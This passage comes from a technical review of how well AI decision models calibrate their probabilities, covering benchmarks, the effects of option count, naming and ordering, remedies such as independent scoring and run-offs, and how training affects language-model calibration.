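| Is the email phishing? | noul | 98.4% | 4.3 | underconfident |
| Does the request comply? | noul | 100% | 3.7 | underconfident |
| Should the assistant block it? | noul | 100% | 3.0 | underconfident |
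| What kind of attack is it? | choice | 100% | 1.8 | underconfident |
| Which clause does it violate? | choice | 99.3% | 0.9 | none detectable |
| What is the user's intent? | choice | 96.3% | 2.8 | overconfident |
| How urgent is the email? | score | 100% | 1.9 | underconfident |
| What priority has the ticket? | score | 87.4% | 2.2 | underconfident |
| How severe is the violation? | score | 75.0% | 2.7 | underconfident |
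| How risky is the message? | score | 98.3% | 1.9 | underconfident |

Some of this underconfidence comes from easy questions, because any probability below 1 is too low when a model makes no mistakes. The priority question is better evidence of underconfidence, since Jev got about one ticket in eight wrong and its probabilities were still too low. The best temperature for that question was 0.66, which turns a split of 0.70 and 0.30 between two levels into 0.78 and 0.22. For the phishing noul, it was 0.21, which turns 0.80 into 0.999.

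Every noul in the table has a higher ratio than every choice question. The smooth calibration error, a version of the ECE that doesn't need bins, shows the difference in absolute terms. On the same 500 emails, it was 0.123 for the phishing noul, 0.014 for the kind of attack and 0.004 for urgency. On the tickets, it was 0.055 for anger, 0.015 for the team and 0.081 for priority. So Jev tended to give less extreme probabilities for nouls than for choice questions, even when both were easy. But the questions differ in content as well as type, so this comparison does not yet isolate the effect of type.

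The exception, guardrail intent, is harder to interpret. Jev was overconfident there, but it made only about 11 mistakes in 300 answers. The ten labels that Claude disputed concerned risk and blocking, so they don't explain the overconfidence, but a content filter prevented Claude from checking 40 of the 150 sampled texts.

The other models show that the same model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Laya's English version was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong. It assigned the right priority to only 34% of tickets, about the same as always choosing the most common level, and its best temperature was 5.04. It identified the kind of attack correctly 76% of the time, but the best temperature there was 0.71, so its probabilities were too low.

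The Kev models were mostly underconfident. Their developers gave them built-in temperatures between 2.1 and 2.4. On ticket priority, the 4B model's best additional temperature was 0.50. Since successive temperatures multiply, this almost cancels the built-in temperature. It may well suit the data the developers used to choose it, but the built-in temperature made the model less calibrated on these tickets.

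### Negation and the order of scores

Sharma and colleagues asked each model whether a customer was angry and then whether the customer was calm. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's sum was off by 0.015 on average, little more than its normal variation, and by 0.022 when the second question was worded more loosely as "Is the tone of this message free of anger?" The English version of Laya was off by 0.60 with the first wording and 0.76 with the second. It mostly answered as if the negation weren't there, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 19% and 12%, respectively.

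Jev was less consistent about phishing. Asking whether an email was legitimate gave a deviation of 0.10. Asking "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" gave 0.23 and lowered accuracy from 99% to 76%. However, the second wording isn't an exact negation, because an email can be harmless and still contain too little evidence for a cautious reader to call it safe.

When the researchers turned the anger noul into a choice between "yes" and "no", none of Jev's answers changed, but its probabilities shifted slightly. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two versions, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.027, the highest of the six models. This is about the difference between two-answer distributions with top-label probabilities of 0.94 and 1.00.

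The worst inconsistency was between yes-or-no and score questions about policy compliance. Jev identified every violation when asked yes-or-no questions, but gave a third of those violations a severity score of 0, which is only for requests that comply. A program that reads only the severity score would let them through.

To test whether scores rise with severity, Sharma and colleagues wrote four series of five complaints, each ordered from minor to severe. One series runs from a typo in a settings menu to a whole team locked out two hours before payroll. They scored each series on scales with three, five and ten levels. Jev's expected level never fell as the complaints became more severe. On the five-level scale, Laya's English version kept only one of the four series in order. It gave the mildest complaints an average of 1.22 and the most severe an average of 2.96, where 0 and 4 would be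 correct.

A correct order is evidence that the model ranks well, but not that it is calibrated. On the ten-level scale, Jev's most probable level matched the intended one for only half of the 20 complaints. Some of this mismatch is due to convention, because nothing in a complaint about a slow report shows that it belongs on level 2 rather than 3.

The ranked probability score (RPS) also accounts for how far predictions are from the correct answer. On ticket priority, Jev's RPS was 0.024, compared with 0.080 for the largest Kev model and 0.169 for Laya's English version. The difference mainly reflects Jev's higher accuracy.

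### A change in how many customers are angry

In another test, Sharma and colleagues resampled the tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the customers were angry. Jev's average probability of anger was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, and it classified every ticket correctly. For Laya's English version, the averages were 0.14, 0.26 and 0.36, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

Jev processes each ticket separately, so it can't have adapted to the new base rates. Its three averages are consistent with scores of about 0.95 for angry tickets and 0.05 for calm ones in every mix. Laya's averages imply about 0.43 for angry tickets and 0.07 for calm ones, so it missed many of the angry customers, and this mattered more as the share of angry customers increased.

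The result is consistent with the earlier proof about base-rate shifts. Such a shift would change the correct probabilities most for vague messages, and the test has few of these because the anger in its tickets is almost always clear from the text.

### When using the probabilities costs more

If some mistakes are worse than others, the most probable answer isn't always the best one. Sharma and colleagues assume a penalty of 2 for each level a ticket's priority is too low and 1 for each level it is too high. Raising the priority from k to k + 1 reduces the penalty by 2 if the true level is above k and increases it by 1 if it isn't. If Fₖ is the probability that the true level is k or lower, raising the priority lowers the expected penalty when 2(1 − Fₖ) > Fₖ, or when the probability that the true level is above k exceeds one third.

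Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40. The rule raises the ticket to level 3 because the expected penalty is 0.60 there and 0.80 at level 2. But if the model is underconfident and level 2 is right for 90% of such tickets, the average penalty is actually 0.90 for raising them and 0.20 for leaving them at level 2.

Using Jev's probabilities instead of always taking its top answer raised the cost per 10,000 tickets from 1,080 to 2,300. The same change raised the cost for the largest Kev model from 4,780 to 7,960, but lowered it from 8,980 to 5,000 for the 4B model, whose top answers were wrong more often. Jev ranked its own errors well, but this didn't help because the rule for using the probabilities compares them with a fixed threshold.

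In the phishing test, the penalty is 20 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, so a program should flag an email when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/21, about 4.8%. Jev gave almost all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. The resulting penalty was 4,820 per 10,000 emails, about the same as for flagging everything, compared with 3,200 for Jev's top answers. Here the difference is less certain, since its confidence interval includes zero. The rule also did worse on a larger sample of 3,000 emails, but all of the difference came from one template.

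### The same fact as a noul and as a choice

On Typedbench, Jev's choice questions were better calibrated than its nouls. Two other tests found the opposite. Molas cites an experiment by distil labs in which the noul was much better calibrated than the choice on the same problem. Distil labs sells a platform for training small, specialised models as an alternative to Jev, so it has a commercial interest in showing Jev's weaknesses. That interest matters less when comparing two of Jev's own question types than when comparing Jev with the company's models. Molas asks what "calibrated probabilities" can mean if the numbers depend on which question type a developer uses.

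*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) compares the three question types on statements whose exact probability follows from the text. The dataset has 92 problems in 365 versions. Some give the probability outright, while others give counts or require Bayes' rule. Each statement appears as a noul, as a choice between "False" and "True", and as a ten-level score from "Completely false" to "Completely true". For the score, Porcedda divides the expected level by 9 to get a number between 0 and 1. Jev answered each question ten times, and its average probability differed from the correct one by 0.08 for nouls, 0.11 for scores and 0.24 for choices. The open model SemIf, which only has choice questions, was off by 0.37.

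The errors in the choice answers follow a pattern. Jev's probability for "True" was very high when the correct value was 0.5 or more, and less regular below that. Porcedda suggests that Jev internally has a third answer, "uncertain", which the choice format removes before it rescales the other two. If the rescaled score μ is the internal probability of "True" and U is the probability of "uncertain", the choice returns

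P(True) = μ / (1 − U), with U = μ^0.53 · (1 − μ)^1.01

where the exponents are fitted values. For μ = 0.40, U is 0.37, and the choice returns 0.40/0.63, about 0.63. A program that acts on any statement more likely true than false would act on the choice answer but not on the corrected one. Reversing the formula reduced the average error of the choice answers from 0.24 to 0.12, on the dataset that Porcedda used for the fit.

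There is reason to doubt the explanation, but the correction could be useful even if the explanation is wrong. The formula takes the whole "uncertain" share from "False", so a statement with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.76 for "True". If Jev merely removed an "uncertain" answer from an otherwise even split, "True" would still get 0.5. A preference for the option "True", because of its name or position, would produce a similar curve. Asking about the negated statement would test for this preference. If the same curve applies, the statement and its negation will each get 0.76 for "True", which sums to 1.52.

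Jev may give more extreme probabilities for choice questions than for nouls, which would explain both sets of results. Typedbench's texts nearly always settle the answer, so probabilities close to 1 are correct and the nouls look underconfident. In Porcedda's dataset, most correct probabilities are intermediate, so the choice answers look overconfident. The larger studies also fit this explanation, since choice answers were overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets and the noul probabilities for Texas crashes varied too little. However, those studies differ in subject and labels as well as question type.

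Deußer and colleagues asked about 940 possibly toxic statements, using both a noul and a five-level score in the same requests, and have published the responses. Comparing the noul with the score's cumulative probabilities would be a direct test on ordinary text and would need no new requests.

### Questions that the text does not settle

Islam quotes a test from a GitHub issue in which Jev had to choose the result of a fair die roll. In 400 trials it chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. That accuracy is consistent with chance, since 76 hits are well within the normal range around the expected 67. No other strategy would be more accurate in the long run, so only the probabilities can show that one model is better than another. If Jev spread the remaining 17.1% evenly over the other faces, its expected Brier score was 1.36, compared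 with 0.83 for a model that gives each face 1/6.

Molas found a similar error reported on social media, a 0.92 probability of heads for a fair coin. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a few posts and Molas doesn't say which question type they used. Porcedda's nouls were within 0.08 of the correct probability on average, so Jev can often reproduce a probability from the text.

Sharma and colleagues made a more realistic case by deleting the customer's tier from the support tickets, so that two neighbouring priorities fit each ticket equally well. A calibrated model should give each priority a probability of about 0.5, which puts the expected level halfway between them. Jev gave its top level an average probability of 0.89, while the Kev models' averages were between 0.28 and 0.51.

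On complete tickets, Jev's accuracy was at most 94.6% and its probabilities were about eight points too low, so its average top-label probability can't have been much above 0.87. Deleting a fact that the rule requires therefore didn't make Jev any less certain, possibly because it treated a missing tier as "no bonus", which makes the rule easier to apply. A person might do the same, so the result could partly reflect an unstated convention.

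The die and the missing tier involve different kinds of uncertainty. The die's outcome is a matter of chance, so even someone who understands the text perfectly should answer 1/6. The ticket's tier is a fact the company could look up, but the text doesn't state it. The correct probability then depends on the share of the company's customers in each tier, a base rate that the text doesn't give either. If 80% of them get the bonus, the higher priority should get a probability of 0.8.

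A third source of uncertainty is the model's own mistakes. A complete ticket contains enough information to determine its priority, but Jev still gets some of these tickets wrong, and its probabilities are lower on those. A model can learn this kind of uncertainty from ordinary labelled questions, because it only has to recognise which ones it tends to get wrong. To learn the uncertainty that comes from chance and missing facts, it would need many examples in which identical inputs have different outcomes. If such examples were rare in Jev's training, that would explain why it is underconfident on complete tickets and overconfident on incomplete ones, but this is a guess.

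The die and coin examples don't measure how well Jev works in ordinary use. The 400 rolls confirm how often a fair die shows a 1, but they test only one kind of request. People also tend to publish such examples because the model fails on them. How much these failures matter depends on how common similar questions are. If 1% of a company's requests have an error of 64 percentage points, like the die, they add at most 0.0064 to the overall ECE. If 30% do, they add up to 0.19.

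The test with the deleted tier is closer to real use than the dice test, because many companies receive tickets with missing details and few ask about dice. Developers can avoid some of these cases by asking what a text states instead of what is true, the standard the coders applied in the Texas crash study. That doesn't work for predictions, such as whether a patient will die in hospital.

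## How the number, names and order of options change the probabilities

A noul always has the same two answers, but developers write the options of a choice question themselves. The model's input includes these options as well as the ticket, so if a company adds a fourth team, renames "billing" or puts the teams in alphabetical order, the model may return different probabilities for the same ticket.

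Softmax divides by a sum over all options, so adding an option lowers the probabilities of the others even if their raw scores stay the same. The raw scores can also change, because in many models the text of one option affects the vectors of the others.

### Why one temperature may not suit two lists

Suppose that the right option's raw score is higher than every rival's by d. With K options and temperature T, softmax gives the right option

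p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−d/T))

For d = 3 and T = 1, this probability is 0.95 among 2 options but only 0.21 among 77. At T = 0.5, it is 0.998 among 2 options and 0.84 among 77. If the model is right 95% of the time on the short list and 84% of the time on the long one, calibration requires T = 1 for the short list and T = 0.5 for the long one. Using T = 1 for both makes the probabilities on the long list 63 points too low, while using T = 0.5 for both makes those on the short list almost five points too high.

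A long list doesn't always need its own temperature. At T = 1, a logit lead of 3 means that each rival is about one-twentieth as likely as the right option. If that is true of all 76 rivals, 0.21 is the correct probability for the right option. But in a list of 77 banking requests, most options have nothing to do with a given message, and their probabilities should be far lower.

Developers use a temperature above 1 to reduce overconfidence, but it also raises the probabilities of irrelevant options. At a temperature of about 2.3, like those built into the Kev models, an option that was 10,000 times less likely than the top option becomes only 55 times less likely. With four such options, the top option's probability drops from 0.9996 to 0.93, which may be a sensible correction. With 149 of them, it drops from 0.985 to 0.27.

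### The same messages with 5 to 150 options

Rafe and Das, who also studied the Texas crash reports, built a benchmark that tests this. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), they gave the same items to eight decision-model checkpoints from six families, including Jev, Laya and Kev, as well as to four open language models and conventional classifiers, some of them trained on each task's own labels. The items include 2,000 synthetic workflow decisions, 800 virtual assistant requests from CLINC150, four social science tasks, and two more datasets covering emotions and banking requests.

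All decision models and language models received the same state, question and option descriptions in the same order. In the main tests, Rafe and Das replaced the names of choice options with neutral identifiers (o1, o2 and so on), so models had to rely on the descriptions. They measured calibration on the probabilities as delivered, on the probabilities at a temperature of 1 where they could recover them, and again after fitting a new temperature on separate labelled cases.

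To isolate the effect of the number of options, the test used the same 600 CLINC150 messages with lists of 5, 20, 50 and 150 options. Each longer list contained the shorter ones, and every list included the right answer. The ECE columns in the table are for the 150-option list.

| Model | Accuracy, 5 options | Accuracy, 150 options | Built-in temperature | ECE as delivered | ECE at T = 1 | ECE, refitted |
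|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 99.0% | 91.3% | undisclosed | 0.032 | – | 0.032 |
| Kev-9B | 98.0% | 85.0% | 2.30 | 0.377 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Kev-0.8B | 93.8% | 68.5% | 2.35 | 0.254 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| decider-2b | 99.5% | 86.0% | 1.30 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Nimble-9B | 98.7% | 86.0% | 1.00 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Laya, multilingual | 94.3% | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

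A temperature fitted on short lists can fail on a long one, as happened with Kev-9B. Its developers chose a temperature of 2.30 on data with few options and reported an ECE of 0.042 on unfamiliar subjects. This temperature barely changed the ECE on the workflow questions, which have two to five options (0.087 instead of 0.092), and more than halved it on the social-science tasks. But with 150 options, it raised the ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average top-label probability was only about 0.47, although 85% of its answers were right. A program that sends answers with a probability below 0.8 to a person would then send many correct ones.

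Jev's ECE with 150 options was 0.032, almost the same as its 0.033 on the workflow questions, and refitting the temperature didn't improve it. Part of such a small error is chance, because each of the ten bins holds only 60 answers. TypeSafe may adjust the temperature to the number of options, as Laya's developers do. Jev's largest calibration errors in the benchmark occurred on short lists, including an ECE of 0.365 on a two-option question about whether an online conversation would turn into a personal attack. Long lists are therefore not the main threat to Jev's calibration, at least when the options are as distinct as those in CLINC150.

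The low error of decider-2b is weaker evidence because its developers trained it on CLINC150. About a quarter of the 800 test messages were also in the data they used to fit its temperature.

Laya's low calibration error is meaningless for a different reason. The model reserves a fixed number of tokens for the options, and the descriptions don't fit when the list is long. In the English version, 50 options need 302 tokens and the limit is 192, so the software cuts every option to its identifier. The model's choice then depends largely on position in the list. With 150 options, the multilingual version is right 0.5% of the time, but its ECE is low because it gives its answers correspondingly low probabilities.

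Splitting a long list of options into stages can lower accuracy. When Rafe and Das had Jev choose first one of ten domains and then one of the 15 intents within it, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 67.3%, mainly because it often chose the wrong domain.

### Names that contradict their definitions

Each option in a choice question has a short name and usually a longer definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests which of the two determines a model's answer. One of its questions asks whether the record of an AI agent's work requires human review. Normally, "yes" means "A human should inspect this run" and "no" means "No human attention is warranted". The paper swaps the two definitions and leaves everything else unchanged. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name, because the same name would now mean the opposite decision.

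The test used 1,200 two-option questions about invoices, agent records, security alerts and customer service. The table shows how often the exchange made a model choose a different definition. The column for Open-Jev, an independent open-weight model, includes 600 further questions.

| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| true / false | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
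| positive / negative | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Repeating the same question changed at most 1.3% of Jev's answers, so random variation can't explain the 32.5%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" gave similar results to the neutral names in all three models. The meanings of "yes" and "no" therefore cause most of the switches. Open-Jev's results are harder to interpret, because it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly even before the exchange.

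In Rafe and Das's version of this test, the exchange changed Jev's decision on 50.5% of the workflow questions and on 84% and 97% of the questions in two social-science tasks. Kev-9B and three other decoder-based models changed at most 6.5% of their workflow decisions. Such models can learn to follow definitions during training. Kev-9B changed 34 percentage points fewer of its workflow decisions than the pretrained network it started from.

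The exchange also damages the ranking of cases. AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. On the workflow questions, Jev's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.31, so Jev tended to give the positive definition a higher probability when it was false than when it was true. Changing the temperature cannot correct a reversed ranking. A regression of outcomes on the log-odds would probably have a negative slope, and a correction fitted with the normal names would be useless.

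The practical risk is an option name that fits its definition only loosely, such as "approved" for invoices that one manager has signed but another still has to check. The exchange tests don't show how large the calibration error would be in such a case, but they show that a careful definition may not override the name.

Neutral identifiers avoid the conflict and reduce Jev's accuracy only slightly. On the workflow benchmark, its accuracy was 73.2% with neutral identifiers and 73.6% with the original option names. The names matter more for Laya. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with letters in questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. In one of these questions, a short computer program returned 0. After the researchers moved the name "0" to the definition "The exact integer result is -17", Laya gave that option its highest probability, 0.41.

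Sun and colleagues also suggest randomising option names during training, but did not test this. Their evidence for neutral names concerns stability and accuracy, not calibration.

The format of the options can also affect the results. One of the models in Rafe and Das's benchmark, this-that-model-1.0, normally received each option's identifier and description joined by a colon. When it received only the description, its accuracy rose by 6.8 points to 93.2% on CLINC150 but fell by 1.1 points on the workflow questions. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular request format as well as a particular list of options. The wording of the question also matters, as Typedbench's test with negated questions showed.

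### Order and added rivals

The order of options often depends on a database query or a web page's layout, which have nothing to do with the decision. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two axioms for choice questions. Order invariance requires that rearranging the options not change any option's probability. Luce's choice axiom requires that adding an option not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two existing options.

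Softmax alone satisfies both. The ratio between the probabilities of options a and b is exp((z_a − z_b)/T), which doesn't depend on the other options. The drop from 0.95 to 0.21 therefore doesn't violate the choice axiom. A model violates the axiom when an option's score depends on its position or on the other options. Luce proved that if a rule gives every option a positive probability and satisfies the axiom, it must assign each option its own fixed weight and divide that weight by the sum of all the weights.

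Teng and colleagues tested Jev and Mercury Decide, a decision model from Inception, on five datasets. As a baseline, they measured how often the answers changed when the list of options stayed the same.

| Test | Jev 1.13 | Mercury Decide |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle changes the answer | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Repeating the same question changes the answer | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| At least one of ten irrelevant additions moves the answer to another original option | 10.9% | 16.0% |
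| The same test with identical copies of the question | 5.1% | 1.5% |

Almost half of Jev's 10.9% would therefore have occurred without any added option. The test also counts a question if any of ten candidates changes the answer, so 10.9% is not the rate for an ordinary addition. When the researchers added one irrelevant option to each question, an average of 2.9 points of probability moved between Jev's original options.

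*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, found a similar rate for Jev. Shuffling the options changed 5.3% of Jev's answers, compared with 9.8% for Mercury Decide and 13.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. For five open decision models, the rates ranged from 12.3% to 30.6%, with Laya's the highest. The effect grows with the number of options. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a language model, as a decision model, shuffling changed 4.7% of its answers to banking questions with two options and 17.0% with twenty.

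Models' tendency to favour the first option, which TypeSafe's documentation warns about, can't fully explain why reordering the options changes the answers. In another test with twenty options, Huang and colleagues shuffled only the 17 to which Qwen3-8B gave the lowest probabilities. The other three kept their positions and letters, but 15.3% of the answers still changed, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed when all twenty were shuffled.

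These flips can show overconfidence even without knowing the correct answers. If an answer changes after a shuffle, at most one of the two answers can be right, so if a share f of all answers changes, the average accuracy over the two orders is at most 1 − f/2. Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B score each option on its own. On questions where the top option then had a probability below 0.8, a shuffle changed more than a third of the answers, so average accuracy was below 84%. But when the model was given the whole list, it still gave its top label an average probability of about 93% on these least certain questions. Assuming that a shuffle leaves this average roughly the same, the model was overconfident by at least nine percentage points on them.

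By the same argument, Jev's accuracy could be at most about 97%. Its actual accuracy in that study was 80.6%, well below that limit, so the flips alone don't show whether its probabilities were too high.

### When a calibrated model should violate the choice axiom

Order invariance is compatible with calibration, because rearranging the list doesn't change which answer is right. The choice axiom, however, can conflict with calibration. Suppose that, among tickets with a certain wording, half belong to the technical team and half to billing. The company then creates a refunds team, which takes half of those billing tickets. The correct probabilities are now 0.50 for technical, 0.25 for billing and 0.25 for refunds. The ratio of technical to billing has doubled, but the choice axiom requires it to stay at 1.

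Teng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for near-duplicate options. Under the choice axiom, adding a duplicate reduces the probability of every other option proportionally, when it should reduce only that of the option it duplicates. They recommend merging duplicates before asking the question. Merging doesn't help with the refunds team, which is a separate destination. Adding that team changes the labels as well as the list of options, so the company needs new labelled tickets to check the probabilities.

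Adding an option that is never the right answer shouldn't change the ratios between the other options' probabilities, so the test with irrelevant options identifies real errors. However, it can't show whether the original probabilities were accurate.

### Five remedies and what they improve

Developers can reduce the effects of order in several ways. The table's figures for the first four remedies come from Teng and colleagues' tests with the open models Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. The figures for the run-off come from Huang and colleagues, who used the same models without additional training.

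| Remedy | Cost | Answers changed by a shuffle | Shown to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling options during training | fine-tuning | about 6%, down from 12% and 20% | stability |
| Sorting options alphabetically | almost none | 0%, but 7–9% if the sorting is reversed | stability for a fixed list |
| Averaging over rotations | K listings of K options | 2–3% | stability |
| Scoring options independently | fine-tuning of a model with open weights | 0% | stability, with calibration about the same |
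| Run-off | K separate questions, then a few short listings | 0% | stability |

Shuffling the options during training teaches a model to rely less on position, but the improvement levels off. After three rounds of training, about 6% of the answers still depended on the order. Sorting the options alphabetically means the model gets the same request whatever order the list arrives in. Alphabetical order is still arbitrary, and adding an option shifts every option after it. But a company that always uses the same list can at least measure and correct its probabilities for that one order.

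Averaging over rotations puts each option in each position once and averages the log probabilities. With twenty options, the model has to process the full list twenty times. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this averaging reduced Jev's flips from 5.3% to 2.2% and raised its accuracy by about one point.

Taking the geometric mean of each option's probabilities over the rotations, then rescaling the means to sum to 1, never gives a higher log-loss than the average log-loss of the individual rotations. Before rescaling, the log-loss equals that average. The means sum to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers them and therefore never raises the log-loss. But a lower log-loss can come from better ranking as well as from better calibration, so this doesn't show that the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

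Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 scores each option independently. The model reads the state and question once, then reads each option in a separate block that starts at the same position and can't draw on the others. Each option's raw score is the log-odds of "yes" to the question of whether it is the right answer, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Reordering or adding options therefore can't change an existing option's score.

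Prism-1 used the least compute of the methods measured, and its accuracy was within one point of a model trained on the same data with shuffled lists. Its ECE was 0.053 with Gemma and 0.054 with Qwen, compared with 0.049 and 0.054 for the model trained on shuffled lists. Removing all dependence on the options' order and on competing options did not improve calibration. Either most of the calibration error had other causes, or the method introduced about as much error as it removed.

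Independent scoring also prevents the model from comparing options, which it needs to do for answers such as "none of the above". Teng and colleagues found that allowing comparisons didn't raise accuracy by more than the normal variation between training runs. The narrow model of Antunes and colleagues compares the options only after the main network has processed them. It guarantees that the order of the options doesn't change their probabilities, but it doesn't satisfy the choice axiom.

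The run-off in *Consider, Then Choose* combines the two approaches. The model first scores every option on its own and keeps at least three candidates that together have at least 99% of the probability. It then compares only these candidates, placing each in every position once. With twenty options and four candidates, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 options instead of the 400 needed to average over all rotations. On banking questions with twenty options, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds instead of 308. The run-off needs no training and also works with closed models. With Jev, it reduced flips to 0.9%, and the remaining flips came from Jev's variation between identical requests.

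The method is less suited to reasoning questions, where the right answer is more often dropped before the final comparison. Huang and colleagues judged it by accuracy, stability and speed, so its effect on calibration remains open. The final comparison divides nearly all the probability among the candidates. Averaging the short listings lowers the top-label probability when their results differ, which could reduce overconfidence. If they all favor the same wrong answer, the model will be as confident as before.

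## How this differs from the calibration of frontier language models

The run-off uses Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, to produce probabilities over a list of options. Any language model can do this, so decision models have an advantage in calibration only if their probabilities are more accurate.

### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A developer can estimate a language model's confidence by reading the probability of the answer token, asking the model to state its confidence, or running the same request several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different numbers for the same question.

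Suppose a program asks a language model to reply with the name of a team. For the first token of the reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gives 0.42 to "technical", 0.08 to "billing" and 0.50 to "The", the program discards "The" and rescales the other two to 0.84 and 0.16. Each of these token probabilities estimates how likely the model is to produce that answer next, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right.

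Token probabilities may also be unavailable. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, so some levels of a nine-point scale get no probability. It returns no token probabilities when the model reasons first, and Anthropic doesn't report them. Even an open model can fail to provide a usable probability. When a prompt about the sentiment of tweets contained no example answers, Qwen3.8-27B replied in full sentences to 941 of 945 tweets, which left no answer token to read.

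Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes as text, such as "90%". It works with every model, but models tend to write round numbers, as people do. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for probabilities on 11 yes-or-no datasets. Each model used only 16 to 23 different values, mostly ending in 0 or 5, while one model's token probabilities took 41,671 different values. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a probability by at most 0.025, so it adds little calibration error. But choosing a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 gives a company little extra control, because hardly any answers fall between those values. More detailed instructions raised one model's number of distinct values from 28 to 179, but lowered its AUC, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.79 to 0.66.

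Repeated sampling estimates how consistently a model arrives at an answer. For a model that reasons in text before answering, this differs from the token probability:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Here x is the request, r is a possible reasoning text and a is the answer. Sampling many replies to the same request estimates the left-hand side, P(a | x). The probability of the answer token in a single reply is only P(a | x, r), where r is the reasoning the model wrote in that reply. If 70 of 100 runs conclude that a ticket is urgent, each with a token probability of 0.99, a developer who looks at one of those 70 runs sees 0.99 and would need many runs to get the estimate of 0.70.

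Sampling takes a lot of compute, though. At a true agreement of 0.70, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.14, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 84 runs. Agreement also can't be used to detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If it misreads a refund policy the same way in all 84 runs, agreement is 100% even though the answer is wrong.

### What preference training did to GPT-4

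Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, usually with the log-loss. The log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is plausible that the model would be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, OpenAI's 2023 report gave an ECE of 0.007 on part of the MMLU exam questions before the training that turned the model into a chatbot, and 0.074 afterwards.

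That later training rewards replies that people prefer. One proposed explanation for the damage is that the reward models used in this training score confident replies higher, whatever their quality. The paper also cites work from 2022 in which a temperature adjustment largely restored calibration, so the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

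Verbalised confidence, where the model writes down how confident it is, seemed to avoid the problem. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Claude models, it was often better calibrated than a probability estimated from repeated samples, in some cases with half the calibration error.

### Why rewarding right answers makes a model certain

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. As explained earlier, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes probabilities towards 1. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training on mathematics, and that the model was confident in wrong answers too.

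*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared this training with ordinary supervised training. Both methods started from the same Qwen3 models and used 500 labelled examples per task. In the supervised version, the model answers immediately, and the log-loss applies to the answer token. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model reasons first and earns a reward only for the right answer. The table shows the 8B model's results on commonsense questions like those it trained on, and on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that it didn't train on.

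| Training | Commonsense: accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ share wrong | XSTest: accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 0.86 | 83.6% | 0.155 | 0.94 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 | 0.32 | 86.8% | 0.068 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.91 | 86.2% | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement with calibration penalty | 82.4% | 0.106 | 0.60 | 88.7% | 0.064 | 0.57 |

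Ratios near 1 again indicate near-certainty about almost every answer. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE slightly, but only because the model made fewer mistakes.

To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of the replies, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. A reward can only favour replies that a model already produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence. In a second experiment, they replaced the model's reasoning with text from another question that argued for a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token thus indicates what the reasoning concluded, but its probability contains almost no information about whether that conclusion is right.

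Their remedy trains the answer token separately. If the answer is right, the target is a probability of 1 for it, and if it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for all K options. This reduces overconfidence but can't remove it entirely. The log-loss is lowest at the average target, so for answers that are right with probability q, the best token probability is

q + (1 − q)/K

instead of q. With two options, an answer that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. On a content-moderation dataset with two options, the 8B model was right 88.5% of the time, so this effect alone would produce an ECE of about 0.058. The measured ECE was 0.071.

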